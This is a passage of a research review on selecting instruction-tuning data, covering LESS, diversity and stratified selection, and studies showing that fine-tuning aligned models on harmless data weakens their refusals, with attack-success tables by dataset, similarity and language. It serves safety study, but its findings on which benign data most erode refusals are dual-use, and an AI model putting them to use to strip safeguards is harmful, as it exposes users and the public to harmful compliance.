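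LESS needs its warm-up to do much better than random selection. When Xia and colleagues skipped the warm-up and took gradients from Llama 2 7B or Llama-2-7B-Chat as released, the selected data gave an average of 46.2 over three benchmarks, compared with 46.0 for random data and 49.3 for LESS with the warm-up. Computing gradients for a pool of about 270,000 examples took 48 hours on one GPU, though comparing the stored gradients with a new target then took less than a minute.

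### Results on the target task

The original experiments used models that are now old, but they shaped later work. The data pool combined Dolly, two collections of older language tasks and a set of human-written conversations. It contained no obvious examples of the three target benchmarks: MMLU, TydiQA and BBH (a set of hard reasoning problems). The target set for TydiQA had only nine examples, one per language.

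| Benchmark and base model | Random 5% | LESS 5% | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Llama 2 7B | 46.5 | 50.2 | 51.6 |
| MMLU, Llama 2 13B | 53.4 | 54.0 | 54.5 |
| MMLU, Mistral 7B | 60.0 | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| TydiQA, Llama 2 7B | 52.7 | 56.2 | 54.0 |
| TydiQA, Llama 2 13B | 53.0 | 54.6 | 54.3 |
| TydiQA, Mistral 7B | 56.9 | 60.3 | 57.7 |
| BBH, Llama 2 7B | 38.9 | 41.5 | 43.2 |
| BBH, Llama 2 13B | 47.0 | 50.6 | 50.8 |
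| BBH, Mistral 7B | 54.5 | 56.0 | 53.0 |

LESS beat random selection in all nine cases, by 0.6 to 3.7 points, and beat training on the whole pool in five. Data selected using Llama 2 7B also helped the other two models, so a developer can run the compute-heavy part of selection on a smaller model. Training directly on the handful of target examples drastically lowered performance.

LESS and RDS+ differ both in how they represent examples as vectors and in how they select from them, so comparing the methods directly can't show which difference accounts for a better result. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz et al., 2026) varied representation and selection separately. It compared LESS gradients, RDS+ and sentence embeddings on five target tasks, using Tulu V2, a pool of about 198,000 examples.

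They first checked whether distance from the target examples predicts the loss after training. For each representation, they sorted the pool into ten bands from nearest to farthest, trained Llama 2 7B on 500 examples from each band, and measured the loss on the target examples. With LESS gradients, the loss rose steadily with distance. With RDS+ and sentence embeddings, the relation was weak, and for some tasks the farthest band gave the lowest loss.

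However, a lower loss did not reliably mean a better score. Among models trained on the nearest band, those trained on data selected with sentence embeddings outperformed those trained on data selected with LESS on four of the five tasks, despite a much higher loss on the target examples. The first-order argument concerns only loss, and Xia and colleagues had already warned that loss and accuracy can diverge after instruction tuning. A target answer is one particular wording, and a model can become less likely to produce that wording while getting more answers right.

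Nayak and colleagues compared selection methods using training sets of 500 to 10,000 examples. LESS gradients gave the best scores on BBH, TydiQA and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), while RDS+ did best on GSM8K's school mathematics problems. Random selection was often behind with small training sets but became competitive with larger ones.

The selection rule also affected results. The original LESS rule scores each candidate by its best match to any target example and keeps the highest-scoring candidates, so a few target examples with many close neighbours can determine most of the selection. Cycling through the target examples and picking the nearest remaining candidate for each worked better at small budgets. The original rule consistently trailed on three of the five tasks. At larger budgets, methods that spread the selection over all the target examples at once did better than cycling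 through them.

Much of this ranking did not hold for a different pool. With Dolci Instruct, a newer collection that includes tool use, mathematics and safety examples, RDS+ and sentence embeddings often matched or beat LESS on three tasks, and no selection method was consistently best. A newer base model, Qwen3 4B, scored higher on MMLU-Pro without tuning than after tuning on any selected subset. The best method in a published comparison may not be the best for another pool, and it is worth testing the untuned model as well.

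The paper also offers a mathematical reason why random selection catches up. Its upper bound on the closest subset's advantage has several terms, and the leading one shrinks as *B*^(−1/*d*), where *B* is the budget and *d* is the number of dimensions. LESS vectors have 8,192 dimensions, so raising the budget from 500 to 10,000 shrinks that term by less than 0.04%. The bound would fall faster if the vectors vary in far fewer dimensions, as the researchers suggest, but it also assumes a bowl-shaped loss, which language models don't have. A simpler reason may be that a pool holds a limited number of close matches for any target.

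None of these experiments measured refusals. They also started from base models, where the main danger is that selection discards the refusals in the pool. A developer who selects examples from Dolci Instruct that resemble school math problems would probably drop nearly all its safety examples, because refusals to help with crimes have little in common with math problems.

Selecting for a target can also damage abilities outside it. *Training Data Selection with Gradient Orthogonality for Efficient Domain Adaptation* (2026) argues that LESS can select examples that conflict with general abilities, such as medical misconceptions chosen for a medical target. The paper says LESS does not account for "safety", but it uses the word to mean preserving general abilities, not refusals.

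### Task data that resemble the safety data

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, suspected that fine-tuning damages an aligned model's refusals more when the task data closely resemble the safety data from earlier training. They reasoned that similar data activate the same internal pathways, so training on the task changes the weights that produce refusals.

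In a preliminary test, they examined similarity within the task data. They used Llama-2-7B-Chat's hidden states to sort Alpaca into 20 clusters, chose one with many requests for lists ("Give three tips for staying healthy"), and tuned the model on 100 random examples from it. They compared this with tuning on the 100 Alpaca examples closest to explicitly harmful pairs, and did the same with Dolly.

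| Tuning data (100 examples) | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0% |
| Alpaca, closest to harmful pairs | 40.7% |
| Alpaca, list cluster | 56.3% |
| Dolly, closest to harmful pairs | 52.3% |
| Dolly, one cluster | 68.7% |
| Explicitly harmful pairs | 75.0% |

Training on 100 harmless requests for lists did most of the damage to refusals that 100 harmful pairs did. The researchers concluded that any tightly grouped set, not just lists, would make the model overfit and lose its refusals. Their test doesn't establish this, because they report only one cluster per dataset, and the examples they print from the Dolly cluster are also lists, such as names sorted into singers and DJs, or the world's oceans. A fair test would include a tight cluster in another format, such as short essays. They also didn't compare the clusters with a random set of 100 examples. In an experiment that *Follow the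 Gradient* (2026) summarises, such a set raised the attack success rate to only 13%, while 100 harmless examples with gradients close to those of unsafe answers raised it above 70%.

The main experiment varied the safety data instead. Meta has not released the data it used to align Llama-2-Chat, so Hsiung and colleagues built their own aligned models. They tuned base Llama 2 models on 52,000 general conversations mixed with safety data. The safety data paired 7,774 harmful prompts with Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers. For each later task, they ranked the safety examples by their average cosine similarity to the task's examples, using the hidden state of the answer's last token. They then aligned separate models on the 1,000 or 5,000 most similar safety examples, the same number of least similar examples, or a random set of the same size.

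Next, the researchers tuned every model on the later task, which was one of four. Two were ordinary tasks, Alpaca and SAMSum, a set of 16,000 chat conversations with summaries. The other two were the 100 list examples and the 100 explicitly harmful pairs. A moderation model then judged the tuned models' answers to a standard set of harmful prompts. The researchers call the resulting ASR a harmfulness score.

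| Model and later task | Safety examples | ASR, most similar | ASR, random | ASR, least similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before the task | 5,000 | 7.0% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 7B, after Alpaca | 5,000 | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| 7B, after SAMSum | 5,000 | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% |
| 7B, before the task | 1,000 | 21.7% | 21.7% | 21.3% |
| 7B, after Alpaca | 1,000 | 48.3% | 56.3% | 45.3% |
| 7B, after SAMSum | 1,000 | 55.0% | 48.7% | 47.7% |
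| 13B, before the task | 5,000 | 16.7% | 11.3% | 10.3% |
| 13B, after Alpaca | 5,000 | 52.8% | 53.3% | 48.7% |
| 13B, after SAMSum | 5,000 | 80.3% | 76.3% | 70.0% |
| 13B, before the task | 1,000 | 30.0% | 28.7% | 24.7% |
| 13B, after Alpaca | 1,000 | 56.0% | 59.3% | 50.3% |
| 13B, after SAMSum | 1,000 | 85.7% | 80.0% | 77.0% |

The models aligned on the least similar examples kept the most refusals in every row. Two results match the paper's headline figure, a gap of up to 10.33 points between the most and least similar subsets. One is the 13B model with 5,000 safety examples after SAMSum, in the table above. The other is the 7B model with 5,000 safety examples after Alpaca, when the researchers mixed 3% safety data into the Alpaca examples. In this second result, the ASR was 27.7% with the most similar subset and 17.3% with the least similar.

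Neither figure is typical. Without the added safety data, the 7B gaps on the ordinary tasks were 3.0 to 7.3 points. The 13B models aligned on similar data were already less safe before the later task, and more than half of the 10.33-point gap on SAMSum may have existed by then. The exact share is unclear because the earlier figures are averages over the four tasks and can't simply be subtracted. Google's Gemma 2 2B showed a larger gap on SAMSum, 20 points, with 1,000 safety examples.

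One comparison showed the opposite result. After training on explicitly harmful pairs, the 7B models with 5,000 safety examples had an ASR of 69.7% for the least similar subset and 67.0% for the most similar.

The least similar subset gave a lower ASR than the most similar subset in 51 of 52 comparisons across two Llama 2 models, two Gemma 2 models and a small Qwen3 model, with and without extra defences. This consistency is more convincing than any single gap, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because many of the gaps are only a few points, the researchers report no repeated runs, and the comparisons share models and test prompts. On the other hand, comparisons between the larger subsets understate the contrast because the subsets overlap. The most and least similar 5,000 of the 7,774 examples have 2,226 in common.

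The effect of similarity is small relative to the total loss of safety. A 7B model aligned on the 1,000 least similar examples went from 21% unsafe answers to 45% after fine-tuning on Alpaca, compared with 48% for one aligned on the most similar examples. The number of safety examples mattered more. Aligning the 7B model on all 7,774 examples gave 32% unsafe answers after Alpaca and 30% after SAMSum, better than either 5,000-example subset. Choosing dissimilar examples therefore looks useful when a developer must limit the safety data, but these results do not justify discarding safety data otherwise.

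Keeping more refusals did not noticeably lower task performance. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the 7B model with 5,000 safety examples scored 6.8 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, when those examples were the least similar subset and 6.9 when they were the most similar. Its SAMSum summaries scored 50.1% for word overlap with human-written ones with the least similar subset and 50.3% with the most similar.

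The proposed mechanism has less support. When the researchers tracked the ASR during training on harmful pairs, it rose slightly faster in the models aligned on similar data, reaching 73% after five steps and 83% after fifteen, compared with 70% and 78% in the other models. But the proposed mechanism involves overlapping pathways and overwritten weights, and this test measures neither.

### A theory of the trade-off

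*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) mathematically analyzes two ways of trying to keep an aligned model safe during fine-tuning. One adds safety data to the task data, and the other limits how far the weights can move.

In the version with safety data, the developer minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

$$\min_\theta \; L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda \, L_{\text{safety}}(\theta)$$

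A larger λ gives safety more weight. The developer may not have the original safety data, so the second loss uses a substitute set. The theory measures damage with two gaps. The safety gap *G*ₛ is the model's loss on the original safety data minus the lowest possible loss, and the capability gap *G*_f is the same difference for the task data.

The results rest on two assumptions. The log-probabilities of answers have to stay within a fixed bound, and the model has to be able to reproduce the answers in the original safety data, the substitute and the task data exactly. The safety gap then satisfies

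$$G_s = O\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\right) + O\big(\|\hat{D} - D_s\|_{TV}\big) + O\big(\mathbb{E}\,\|\mu_s - \hat{\mu}\|_{TV}\big) + O\big(\mathbb{E}\, D_{KL}(\mu_s \,|\, \hat{\mu})\big)$$

*D*ₛ and μₛ denote the prompts and answers of the original safety data, and the symbols with hats denote those of the substitute. TV (total variation) and KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measure how far apart two probability distributions are, and equal zero when they match. Safety is therefore better preserved when λ is large and when the substitute closely resembles the original.

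The bound on the capability gap introduces what the authors call context overlap:

$$G_f \le \lambda \sum_{x \,\in\, \text{both}} \hat{D}(x) \, D_{KL}\big(\hat{\mu}(x) \,|\, \mu_f(x)\big)$$

The sum includes only prompts that occur in both the safety data and the task data, and μ_f stands for the answers in the task data. A shared prompt adds to the bound when its answers in the two datasets differ. For example, if a tenth of the safety prompts also occur in the task data, the divergence between the answers to each shared prompt is 2, and λ is 0.5, then the bound is 0.5 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.1. If the answers are the same in both datasets, or there are no shared prompts, the bound is zero and the safety data cause no loss of capability.

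That last result depends on the strong assumption that some setting of the weights gives the task answer to every task prompt and the safety answer to every other prompt. The proof compares the trained model with this ideal one. In practice, training on one kind of prompt changes answers to another. For example, training on Alpaca weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals even with 500 safety examples mixed in. The theory describes the best possible weights, which a short training run may never reach.

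In the version without safety data, the developer minimises the task loss while keeping the weights within a distance ε of the aligned model's weights θₛ. If the safety loss changes by at most *L* per unit of distance near the aligned model, then

$$G_s(\theta) \le L\varepsilon + G_s(\theta_s)$$

If the loss rises steeply around the aligned model, the developer must keep the fine-tuned model closer to it to guarantee the same safety. A second bound shows that task performance can improve more when the aligned model's gradient on the task data is large and the loss has low curvature. The proof uses a single gradient step, so this bound holds only if that step stays within the permitted distance. Neither bound includes a measure of similarity between datasets.

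The experiments test the formulas by measuring losses and involve no refusals. Chen and colleagues tuned base Llama 2 7B on Orca, a set of general instructions with answers from GPT-4, and treated Orca as the safety data. They then tuned the model on another task with different substitutes for Orca. Alpaca-GPT4, whose answers also come from GPT-4, preserved the Orca loss better than the original Alpaca did, and Orca itself preserved it best. Both results fit the first bound.

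The test of context overlap used Orca as the safety data and varied the task. Code-editing requests gave the smallest capability gap, and Alpaca, whose prompts resemble Orca's, gave a larger one. This fits the second bound only loosely, because the formula counts prompts that occur in both datasets, and two sets of general questions can cover the same topics without sharing any prompts. Code also differs from general text in many ways besides its overlap with Orca. Limiting how far the weights could move kept the loss on Orca low but reduced learning more than adding safety data did.

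### Whether a target must cost refusals

Similarity preserves safety in Chen and colleagues' first theoretical bound but weakens it in Hsiung and colleagues' experiments. These results do not conflict, because they compare different datasets.

| Source | What is compared | Measure | Effect of greater similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | Candidate and target task examples | Cosine of gradients | Lower loss on the target |
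| Hsiung and colleagues | Original safety data and later task data | Cosine of hidden states | More refusals lost |
| Chen and colleagues, safety bound | Original and substitute safety data | Distance between distributions | Smaller safety gap |
| Chen and colleagues, capability bound | Safety prompts and task prompts | Shared prompts, weighted by the difference in answers | Possibly larger capability gap |

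The two comparisons of safety data with task data are the most similar, but they measure different things. Hsiung and colleagues relate lost refusals to a cosine computed at the end of the answer, which is high when the model represents whole prompt-answer pairs from the two datasets similarly. Chen and colleagues' bound concerns the loss in task performance that arises when the same prompt has different answers in the two datasets. They also write that more overlap leads to less safety after tuning, but their safety bound contains no term for overlap between safety and task data.

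*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) reports an experiment closer to a conflict between answers. The researchers rewrote examples from the same source data to make four sets, whose prompts Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the time before tuning. They then tuned the model on each set and found that the damage to its safety was related to its initial refusal rate. Tuning on the original data only changed its harmfulness score from 1.01 to 1.00. Learning to comply with prompts it used to refuse appears to make the model more likely to comply with requests that are really harmful. A task whose prompts the model tends to refuse, such as computer security or toxicology, may therefore be riskier than one that only shares a writing style with the safety data.

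None of this shows that selecting data for a target task must reduce refusals. Hsiung and colleagues held each task dataset fixed and changed the safety data, so they did not test how the choice of task examples affects the same aligned model. Chen and colleagues give upper bounds, which can guarantee that a loss stays small but can't prove that any loss occurs.

The first-order argument shows why there is no general answer. Suppose the two-weight example also includes a refusal, meaning a harmful prompt with a safe answer, whose gradient is (−1, 3). Training on candidate A changes the loss on that refusal by −0.05, which makes the refusal slightly more likely. Training on candidate B changes it by +1.0, which makes the refusal much less likely. If the refusal's gradient were (1, −3), both effects would reverse, but the LESS scores of A and B would not change. An example's similarity to the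 target therefore doesn't determine its effect on refusals. A real model has billions of weights, so there is far more room for examples that help the target and barely affect refusals.

A developer could check this with fairly little compute. Xia and colleagues suggest that their method could select for any measure with a gradient, including a proxy for harmfulness. Once the pool's gradients are stored, also scoring every candidate against a few dozen refusals would take about another minute. The estimate would be rough because it would come from a warmed-up copy of the model and describe single training steps. The developer would still have to test the tuned model.

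## Diverse and stratified selection of task data

Similarity-based selection gathers examples around a target, but a developer who wants a general assistant has no single target and needs a subset that covers the whole pool. Diversity-based rules spread the subset across the pool's embeddings, and stratified rules fix in advance how many examples of each kind to take. On varied pools, both tend to beat random selection slightly. Almost no one has measured how these rules affect refusals, but experiments on whole datasets show that the type of task data strongly affects them.

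### Clustering and k-centre selection

The most common clustering method, k-means, starts by using *k* random examples as cluster centres. It assigns every example to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its examples, and repeats these two steps until no example changes cluster. The developer then selects examples from each cluster.

Greedy k-centre selection does without clusters. It starts from one example and keeps adding the example farthest from those already chosen. If *S* is the selection so far and *d* is the distance between embeddings, the next choice is

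$$x_{\text{next}} = \arg\max_{x \in D \setminus S} \; \min_{s \in S} \, d(x, s)$$

Take a pool of seven examples whose embeddings have only one dimension, and start from the example at 1:

| Position of example | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest choice, after choosing 1 | 1 | – | 1 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 12 |
| Distance to nearest choice, after choosing 1 and 13 | 1 | – | 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 | – |

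The rule adds 13 and then 7. K-means on the same pool, with two centres starting at 2 and 8, groups examples 0, 1 and 2 in one cluster and 6, 7, 8 and 13 in the other. The centres move to 1 and 8.5, no example changes cluster, and the procedure stops. A random draw from the larger cluster picks 13 a quarter of the time, whereas k-centre selection added it first. K-centre selection therefore favours unusual examples, which may teach a rare skill or may be garbled.

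Stock refusals are worded similarly, so embeddings that include the answer may place them close together. K-centre selection could then choose only one of them, whether there are ten or a thousand.

Developers often combine clustering with a quality score. *Clustering and Ranking* (2024) did this with Alpaca and kept 1.96% of it, about 1,000 pairs. In GPT-4's evaluations, the resulting model beat the one trained on all of Alpaca by 32.1% on average. This comparison didn't include a random subset, so it can't show how much the clusters contributed.

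### Why diversity metrics disagree

Suppose a developer can take only two of the seven examples and is choosing between 1 and 13 on the one hand and 1 and 7 on the other. Three common metrics give three different verdicts:

| Metric | 1 and 13 | 1 and 7 | More diverse pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between the chosen examples (higher is better) | 12 | 6 | 1 and 13 |
| Facility location: total distance from each example in the pool to its nearest choice (lower is better) | 18 | 10 | 1 and 7 |
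| Partition entropy over the two clusters (higher is better) | 0.69 | 0.69 | Tie |

Partition entropy is −Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ, where *p*ₖ is the share of the subset that falls in cluster *k*. Both pairs have one example in each cluster, so their entropy is the same. The distance metric is calculated from the chosen examples alone and is higher when they are further apart. Facility location is calculated from the whole pool, so a choice gets a worse score if it leaves a crowded region without a close representative.

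Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, tested which metrics predict performance. They built 53 subsets of 10,000 examples, mostly from a pool of three conversation and instruction datasets, using several diversity rules, random draws and deliberate duplication. They tuned Llama 3 8B on each subset and combined its scores on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, then repeated the test with Qwen2.5 7B on 25 subsets. The table gives each metric's correlation with performance, averaged over two standard correlation coefficients.

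| Metric | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of distinct words | −0.27 | −0.30 |
| Facility location | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Partition entropy | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Sum of cosine distances | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Distance to nearest neighbour | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| NovelSum | 0.97 | 0.90 |

Measures of vocabulary did not predict how well a subset would train a model. Subsets chosen by k-means and k-centre both produced good models, but some metrics scored them too low. The distance metrics underrated the k-means subsets, which take many examples from dense regions such as mathematics and code. Facility location and entropy underrated the k-centre subsets, whose examples differ strongly from one another.

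NovelSum is the researchers' own metric, and it tries to capture both properties. It adds up a novelty score for each example in the subset:

$$v(x_i) = \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{1}{\pi_i(j)} \, \sigma(x_j)^{0.5} \, d(x_i, x_j)$$

Here π*ᵢ*(*j*) is 1 for the nearest neighbour of *xᵢ* in the subset, 2 for the next nearest and so on, so close neighbours count most. The density factor σ is 1 divided by the total distance from *xⱼ* to its ten nearest neighbours in the pool. The same distance therefore counts for more in a crowded region, where a model may still learn different things from two similar mathematics problems.

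The correlation of 0.97 may overstate how well NovelSum can rank sensible subsets. Some of the 53 contained as few as 100 distinct examples, and a metric gets credit for separating these from the rest. A harder test is whether the diversity rules beat random selection from the same pool:

| Rule (10,000 examples) | MT-Bench, Llama 3 8B | AlpacaEval, Llama 3 8B | Combined score, Llama 3 8B | Combined score, Qwen2.5 7B |
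|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.18 | 75.5 | 1.20 | 0.87 |
| k-means | 6.33 | 75.5 | 1.32 | 1.06 |
| Greedy k-centre | 6.33 | 75.3 | 1.31 | 1.45 |
| DEITA's similarity filter alone | 6.17 | 72.6 | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| Greedy NovelSum | 6.47 | 78.1 | 1.55 | – |

On Llama 3 8B, k-means and k-centre selection raised MT-Bench scores by 0.15 on a ten-point scale but did not improve AlpacaEval scores. DEITA's filter did worse than random selection on Llama but clearly better on Qwen. Selecting data greedily to maximise NovelSum gave the largest gain on Llama.

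The benefit of selecting for diversity also depends on the data pool. *Diversity Measurement and Subset Selection for Instruction Tuning Datasets* (2024) found that enforcing diversity helped on the less diverse datasets, but choosing long answers raised the win rate on those datasets more than any other method it compared.

### Coverage against difficulty

Pandia and colleagues asked whether random selection is hard to beat because random subsets closely match the pool's cluster proportions. They tuned Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on three multiple-choice datasets (Social IQa, CommonsenseQA and CosmosQA), using 1%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 75% of the training data. For each subset, they computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence between its cluster proportions and the pool's, which is zero when the proportions match and grows as they differ more.

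Subsets with a higher divergence from the pool gave lower accuracy, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. Subset size may explain part of this, because the correlations combine all the budgets, and a larger subset both resembles the pool more closely and contains more training data.

The researchers then built a selection rule that uses only coverage. They embedded every example with the model they were about to tune, grouped the examples into as many clusters as they wanted to select examples, and drew one at random from each cluster. On the three question-answering datasets, this usually performed about as well as random selection and only occasionally beat it. That fits their explanation, since a random sample already covers a uniform dataset well.

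For a more varied pool, they took 50,000 examples from Tülu 3, a mixture that spans many domains, and tuned OLMo 2 7B:

| Share of the pool | 1% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 25% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, random | 60.9 | 61.2 | 61.6 | 61.9 | 61.7 | 62.2 |
| MMLU, coverage | 61.6 | 62.6 | 62.7 | 62.1 | 62.6 | 62.2 |
| BBH, random | 47.4 | 48.8 | 48.5 | 49.6 | 48.2 | 48.5 |
| BBH, coverage | 48.6 | 48.8 | 49.6 | 48.9 | 48.4 | 48.5 |
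| HumanEval (writing code), random | 30.8 | 36.5 | 31.1 | 36.4 | 37.5 | 45.9 |
| HumanEval, coverage | 30.5 | 31.8 | 34.9 | 39.6 | 40.2 | 45.9 |

Coverage beat random selection in 11 of the 15 comparisons, tied in one and lost in three. Its lead on MMLU was consistent but never more than 1.4 points. On HumanEval, random selection was 4.7 points ahead at the 5% budget and 3.8 points behind at 10%. Random selection's score fell by 5.4 points between those budgets, so differences of this size may be noise. Both rules also scored well below the full pool on code, which suggests that a small general subset contains too few programming examples.

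Choosing the hardest example in each cluster instead of a random one did not improve performance and sometimes reduced it at small budgets. Difficulty scores did not help even when clustering already provided coverage.

### Quotas by task type

Clusters in an embedding space have no names, so a developer can't easily ask for more code or fewer poems. Stratified selection uses named groups. LASER, a method from the German research institute Fraunhofer IIS, combines such groups with scores and clusters. Mirza, Weber and Küch (2025), in *Stratified Selective Sampling for Instruction Tuning with Dedicated Scoring Strategy*, describe these steps:

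1. A small classifier sorts every instruction into one of seven types: mathematics, coding, generation, reasoning, brainstorming, factual questions and extraction. It agreed with human labels on 85% of 80 test questions.
2. A difficulty model estimates how likely an average language model is to fail on the instruction. The researchers trained it on the results of 18 models on about 20,000 questions.
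3. A separate scorer for the task type rates the answer. For mathematics, a model checks each step, and the worst step sets the score. For code, a model reviews the program and proposes a corrected version, and the score falls with the amount of correction.
4. The developer rescales both scores to run from 0 to 1, multiplies them, and sets a quota for each type.
5. Within each type, k-means makes as many clusters as the quota has places, and the highest-scoring example in each cluster fills a place. If even a cluster's best example falls below a cut-off, LASER drops the cluster and gives the place to the best remaining example of that type.

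The researchers drew 100,000 examples from a pool of 707,000 and tuned five base models with 1.7 to 10 billion parameters. Averaged over the models and 13 benchmarks, LASER improved performance more than selecting at random, selecting the longest answers, using DEITA or training on the whole pool, though training on the whole pool worked better for two of the five models. With Mistral 7B, LASER performed best at every sample size from 1,000 examples up, and 50,000 examples were enough to beat the full pool. On MT-Bench, LASER only matched random selection.

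No comparison fills LASER's quotas with random examples, so the benefit of the quotas remains unknown. One experiment suggests it may be small. The researchers built a lopsided pool of 366,000 examples, nearly all from two task types, and drew 25,000 from it. LASER restored the balance and DEITA made the imbalance worse, but random selection performed very slightly better than both.

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing It in Post*, isolated the task mix a little better. They used a language model to label the task type and quality of every example in two large open mixtures, Tülu 3 and SmolTalk. They then sampled about 100,000 examples from each and kept only those of the highest quality, about 80,000 in total. Filtering reduced the share of information-seeking questions to 12%, from 25% in Tülu and 20% in SmolTalk. Llama 3.1 8B did worse on HumanEval when trained on the filtered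 data than when trained on either unfiltered sample.

They then relaxed the quality thresholds slightly to bring back 3,000 examples from underrepresented types. Llama's score rose from 66.6 to 69.5 on GSM8K and from 48.8 to 51.2 on HumanEval, a gain of four problems out of HumanEval's 164. Its average over all 14 benchmarks rose by only 0.2 points and was still lower than after training on the SmolTalk sample alone. A second, smaller model improved at following instructions but got worse on GSM8K.

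### A quota for refusals

None of LASER's seven types is for refusals, and refusals would probably score low. For generation and brainstorming, the quality score is *n*²/*m*, where *m* is the number of constraints in the instruction and *n* is the number that the answer satisfies. With three constraints, an answer that satisfies all of them scores 3, and one that satisfies two scores 1.3. A refusal to write a 200-word threatening letter satisfies neither the length nor the format constraint, so it scores 0. A cluster of such refusals would fall below the cut-off and be excluded.

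A developer can prevent this by making refusals a stratum of their own. Suppose 1% of a pool of 10,000 examples are refusals and the budget is 100:

| Kind of example | Pool | Proportional quotas | 10% for refusals, rest in proportion | Equal quotas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 5,500 | 55 | 50 | 25 |
| Mathematics | 3,300 | 33 | 30 | 25 |
| Code | 1,100 | 11 | 10 | 25 |
| Refusals | 100 | 1 | 10 | 25 |

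In a sample of 100 examples, proportional quotas guarantee one refusal, whereas a random draw contains one only on average. A 10% quota for refusals gives ten and barely changes the shares of the other types. Equal quotas give 25 refusals, but they also more than double the number of code examples and cut the number of writing examples by more than half. If the model's refusal behavior then changed, a developer could not tell whether the added refusals or the new task mix had caused it.

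A quota can require more examples than the pool contains. With a budget of 2,000, a 10% quota requires 200 refusals, but this pool has only 100, so the developer would have to repeat them or find more. Ten refusals, however, may be too few to teach a base model much, given that Bianchi and colleagues used a few hundred. A large quota can also make a model refuse safe prompts. In *DataRx*, mixing a larger share of safety data into GSM8K generally lowered the attack success rate but made the models refuse more of XSTest's safe prompts.

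### Task type and refusals

Task quotas may affect refusals even when the pool contains no safety data. The best evidence comes from Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They tuned seven aligned models of 8 to 32 billion parameters on 1,600 examples from one of five harmless datasets. They repeated each run with three random seeds and used the same LoRA settings throughout. A language model judged the answers to 288 harmful requests. The table counts a run as weakening refusals if the model's compliance rate on these requests rose by at least 10 percentage points.

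| Tuning data | Runs that weakened refusals, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 21 |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 18 |
| Code-Alpaca (programming instructions) | 15 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3 |
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 0 |

The median rise was 22 points for Alpaca and Dolly and 15 for Code-Alpaca. All three GSM8K failures came from one model, OLMo 2 13B, whose compliance rose by 23 to 35 points. Every dataset had the same number of examples and the same training recipe, so neither explains the difference.

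The tuned models' hidden states still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. Cao and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each aligned model's hidden states and applied it unchanged to the tuned versions. At the last token of the request, it separated the two almost perfectly in every model, including one that complied with 92% of the harmful requests. At the last token before the answer, the hidden states for harmful requests had moved towards those for harmless ones, and they had moved further in the models that refused less. These results count against the idea that tuning removes a model's ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

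These results suggest that training an aligned model on a subset dominated by open-ended instructions will reduce its refusals more than training it on one dominated by exam questions. Selecting for high IFD or long answers, both of which seem to favour open-ended writing, could therefore weaken refusals by changing the task mix, but this is an inference. Cao and colleagues trained on one dataset at a time, and nobody knows whether an equal mixture of the two types would reduce refusals half as much as open-ended instructions alone.

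Mathematics data isn't reliably safe either. Alssum and colleagues found that training on it raised the attack success rate of older models, and even a random subset can weaken refusals.

A diverse subset might also harm refusals less than a narrow one, if Hsiung and colleagues are right that tightly grouped examples are especially harmful.

### Language and refusals

Task type usually varies with topic, answer length and format. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) changed only the language of the tuning data. They generated 1,000 harmless instruction-response pairs in the style of Dolly, translated them into eight languages, and tuned six small aligned models on one language at a time. They sent each model 440 harmful prompts, in English and in the language of its tuning data. The table shows how often three of the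 models complied before and after tuning.

| Model | Tuning language | English prompts | Prompts in the tuning language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | English | 30.2% → 65.5% | – |
| Gemma 3 1B | Portuguese | 30.2% → 72.0% | 17.7% → 60.3% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Hindi | 30.2% → 76.8% | 16.6% → 42.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | English | 34.5% → 38.4% | – |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Portuguese | 34.5% → 49.5% | 13.2% → 25.8% |
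| Llama 3.2 1B | Hindi | 34.5% → 50.5% | 23.0% → 13.7% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | English | 83.2% → 69.8% | – |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2% → 72.5% | 65.7% → 43.0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Hindi | 83.2% → 36.5% | 42.3% → 4.8% |

After tuning on Hindi, Llama 3.2 1B complied with more harmful prompts in English and fewer in Hindi, so an English test alone would have wrongly suggested that compliance had also risen for Hindi users. Qwen's lower compliance probably does not reflect better safety, because it also complied with fewer harmless requests after tuning, which suggests that the model was breaking down.

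Task scores did not reflect these changes. On a short version of MMLU, higher scores were associated with more harmful compliance for some models and less for others. Hawkins and colleagues concluded that changes in safety are largely independent of changes in capability.

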